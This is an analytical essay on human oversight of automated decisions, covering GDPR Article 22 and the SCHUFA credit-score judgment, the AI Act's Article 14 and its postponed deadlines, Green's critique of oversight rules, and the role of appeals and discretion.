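Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation might therefore try to stay outside Article 22 by giving a person the final say.

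SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly calculated credit scores but left lending decisions to its customers. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked to see the data it held about her. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also pointed out that it didn't make the lending decisions.

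In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA had automated. The score significantly affected the applicant because lenders drew on it "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

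The judges also worried that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring if it had made no decision, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. The exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

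Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the judgment depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. Lenders could legally have ignored the scores, but the court looked at how much the scores influenced them in practice. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by adding a human who approves everything.

However, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody is checking. According to Green, European and British regulators warn in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. By that test, a loan officer who overrode good advice at random would look more independent than one who checked it carefully and agreed. To know whether oversight is real, a regulator needs to see how officers handle the cases, as well as how often they disagree.

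Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed amending it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped this change. On 21 October, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed a position on the wider reform. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the reform was not yet law.

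### Article 14 of the AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it.

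These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered through EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

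The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and the second group includes AI in medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

The same amendment softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" and now have to take measures to support its development.

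Article 14 is right to recognise automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak protection against it. In Skitka's flight simulator, participants told to verify every instruction still obeyed more than half of the wrong ones. It is also much easier for a provider to show that an override button works than to show that people will press it in the right cases.

### Green's case against oversight rules

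Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and material about risk scores. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on an ability people mostly lack.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions give agencies a reason to add someone who approves the output without scrutiny. Giving officials discretion to override the output goes further, but Green cites evidence that they use this discretion badly. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were, while US judges often overrode risk scores in harmful ways.

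Rules on meaningful oversight don't define it precisely, but they usually expect overseers to understand the algorithm, consider all relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green argues that many officials already have that authority and use it badly, that explanations often increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after training. It is also odd that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

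Green's second objection is that oversight rules help agencies defend poor systems. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than human judgement and, when people criticise it, reply that a human makes the decision. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but described it as merely a "second opinion" when the public raised concerns.

Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the score, it should have kept judges from using it until it was better.

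Green doesn't propose letting algorithms decide alone. If an algorithm is so unreliable that officials often need to override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Green acknowledges that workers at the Allegheny County hotline overrode many mistaken scores, and people in other studies improved on an AI when they knew the subject well or had information it lacked. But Green's proposal depends only on the weaker claim that an agency can't assume its staff can oversee an algorithm, which the evidence supports well.

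The argument that human oversight helps keep bad systems in use by giving them cover is harder to test. Green shows that officials and courts cite human oversight when they defend algorithms, but we can't infer from this how many bad systems they would have abandoned if they couldn't cite it.

### Appeals

One reply to Green is that people need someone who can change a decision when they contest it. Overriding a contested decision differs from routine checking because the person affected starts the review and can supply facts the algorithm never had, such as proof that a debt in the records belongs to someone else.

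Appeals can also direct reviewers to the cases where mistakes are most common. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 10% of the rightly refused do, the reviewer sees 125 cases, and 24% of those refusals are wrong, compared with 5% overall.

| | Review every refusal | Review only appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 125 |
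| Wrong refusals corrected | 40 | 24 |
| Right refusals mistakenly reversed | 19 | 2 |
| Net reduction in errors | 21 | 22 |

Reviewing only appeals reduces errors by about as much as reviewing everything, and takes an eighth of the work. The new information that people supply would probably help the reviewer reduce errors further.

Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden of challenging a decision on the people it has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to do so. In the example, 20 wrongly refused people never appeal, and they may be the ones who most needed help. Correcting a decision can also take so long that the harm is already done. Appeals work better if the organisation tells people about the decision and how to challenge it. Green says people subject to automated decisions often don't learn this.

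### Cases that no model foresaw

Algorithms apply rules fixed in advance, so they can't adapt to situations those rules don't cover. A model trained on school records has no useful information about a refugee who applies without any, whereas an admissions officer can ask for an interview or set another test.

Green advises agencies to change or stop using an algorithm that ignores something important. That works for gaps the agency knows about, but not for circumstances nobody has thought of. Abandoning a generally useful model because an unusual case will someday arise would be excessive. Letting staff override it seems more reasonable.

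Most of the experiments can't show how valuable overrides are in extraordinary cases, because they used cases for which the researchers already had the relevant facts and the right answer. Even real records may contain too few extraordinary cases to affect an average. The power to override also helps only if someone notices that a case is extraordinary, and staff who approve recommendations without reading the files won't notice that a refugee's records are missing.

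### Values that accuracy leaves out

A bail algorithm may correctly predict that a defendant who is a single parent has a 30% chance of missing court. The judge still has to decide whether that risk justifies detention, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't settle that. A judge who releases the defendant may fully accept the prediction but give more weight to the harm detention would do, so it would be a mistake to count the release as a failure to follow good advice.

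Green also recognises the value of discretion, and cites the researcher Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. The argument supports a role for people in deciding what matters, even where the algorithm is better at prediction, without requiring a general right to have a human decide everything.

However, the algorithm can influence that judgement too. Green cites simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, although they were still free to consider anything else.

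Discretion can also let judges act on values that the law rejects. In other research that Green cites, judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A court that defends overrides as a way to show mercy therefore needs to check which defendants receive it.
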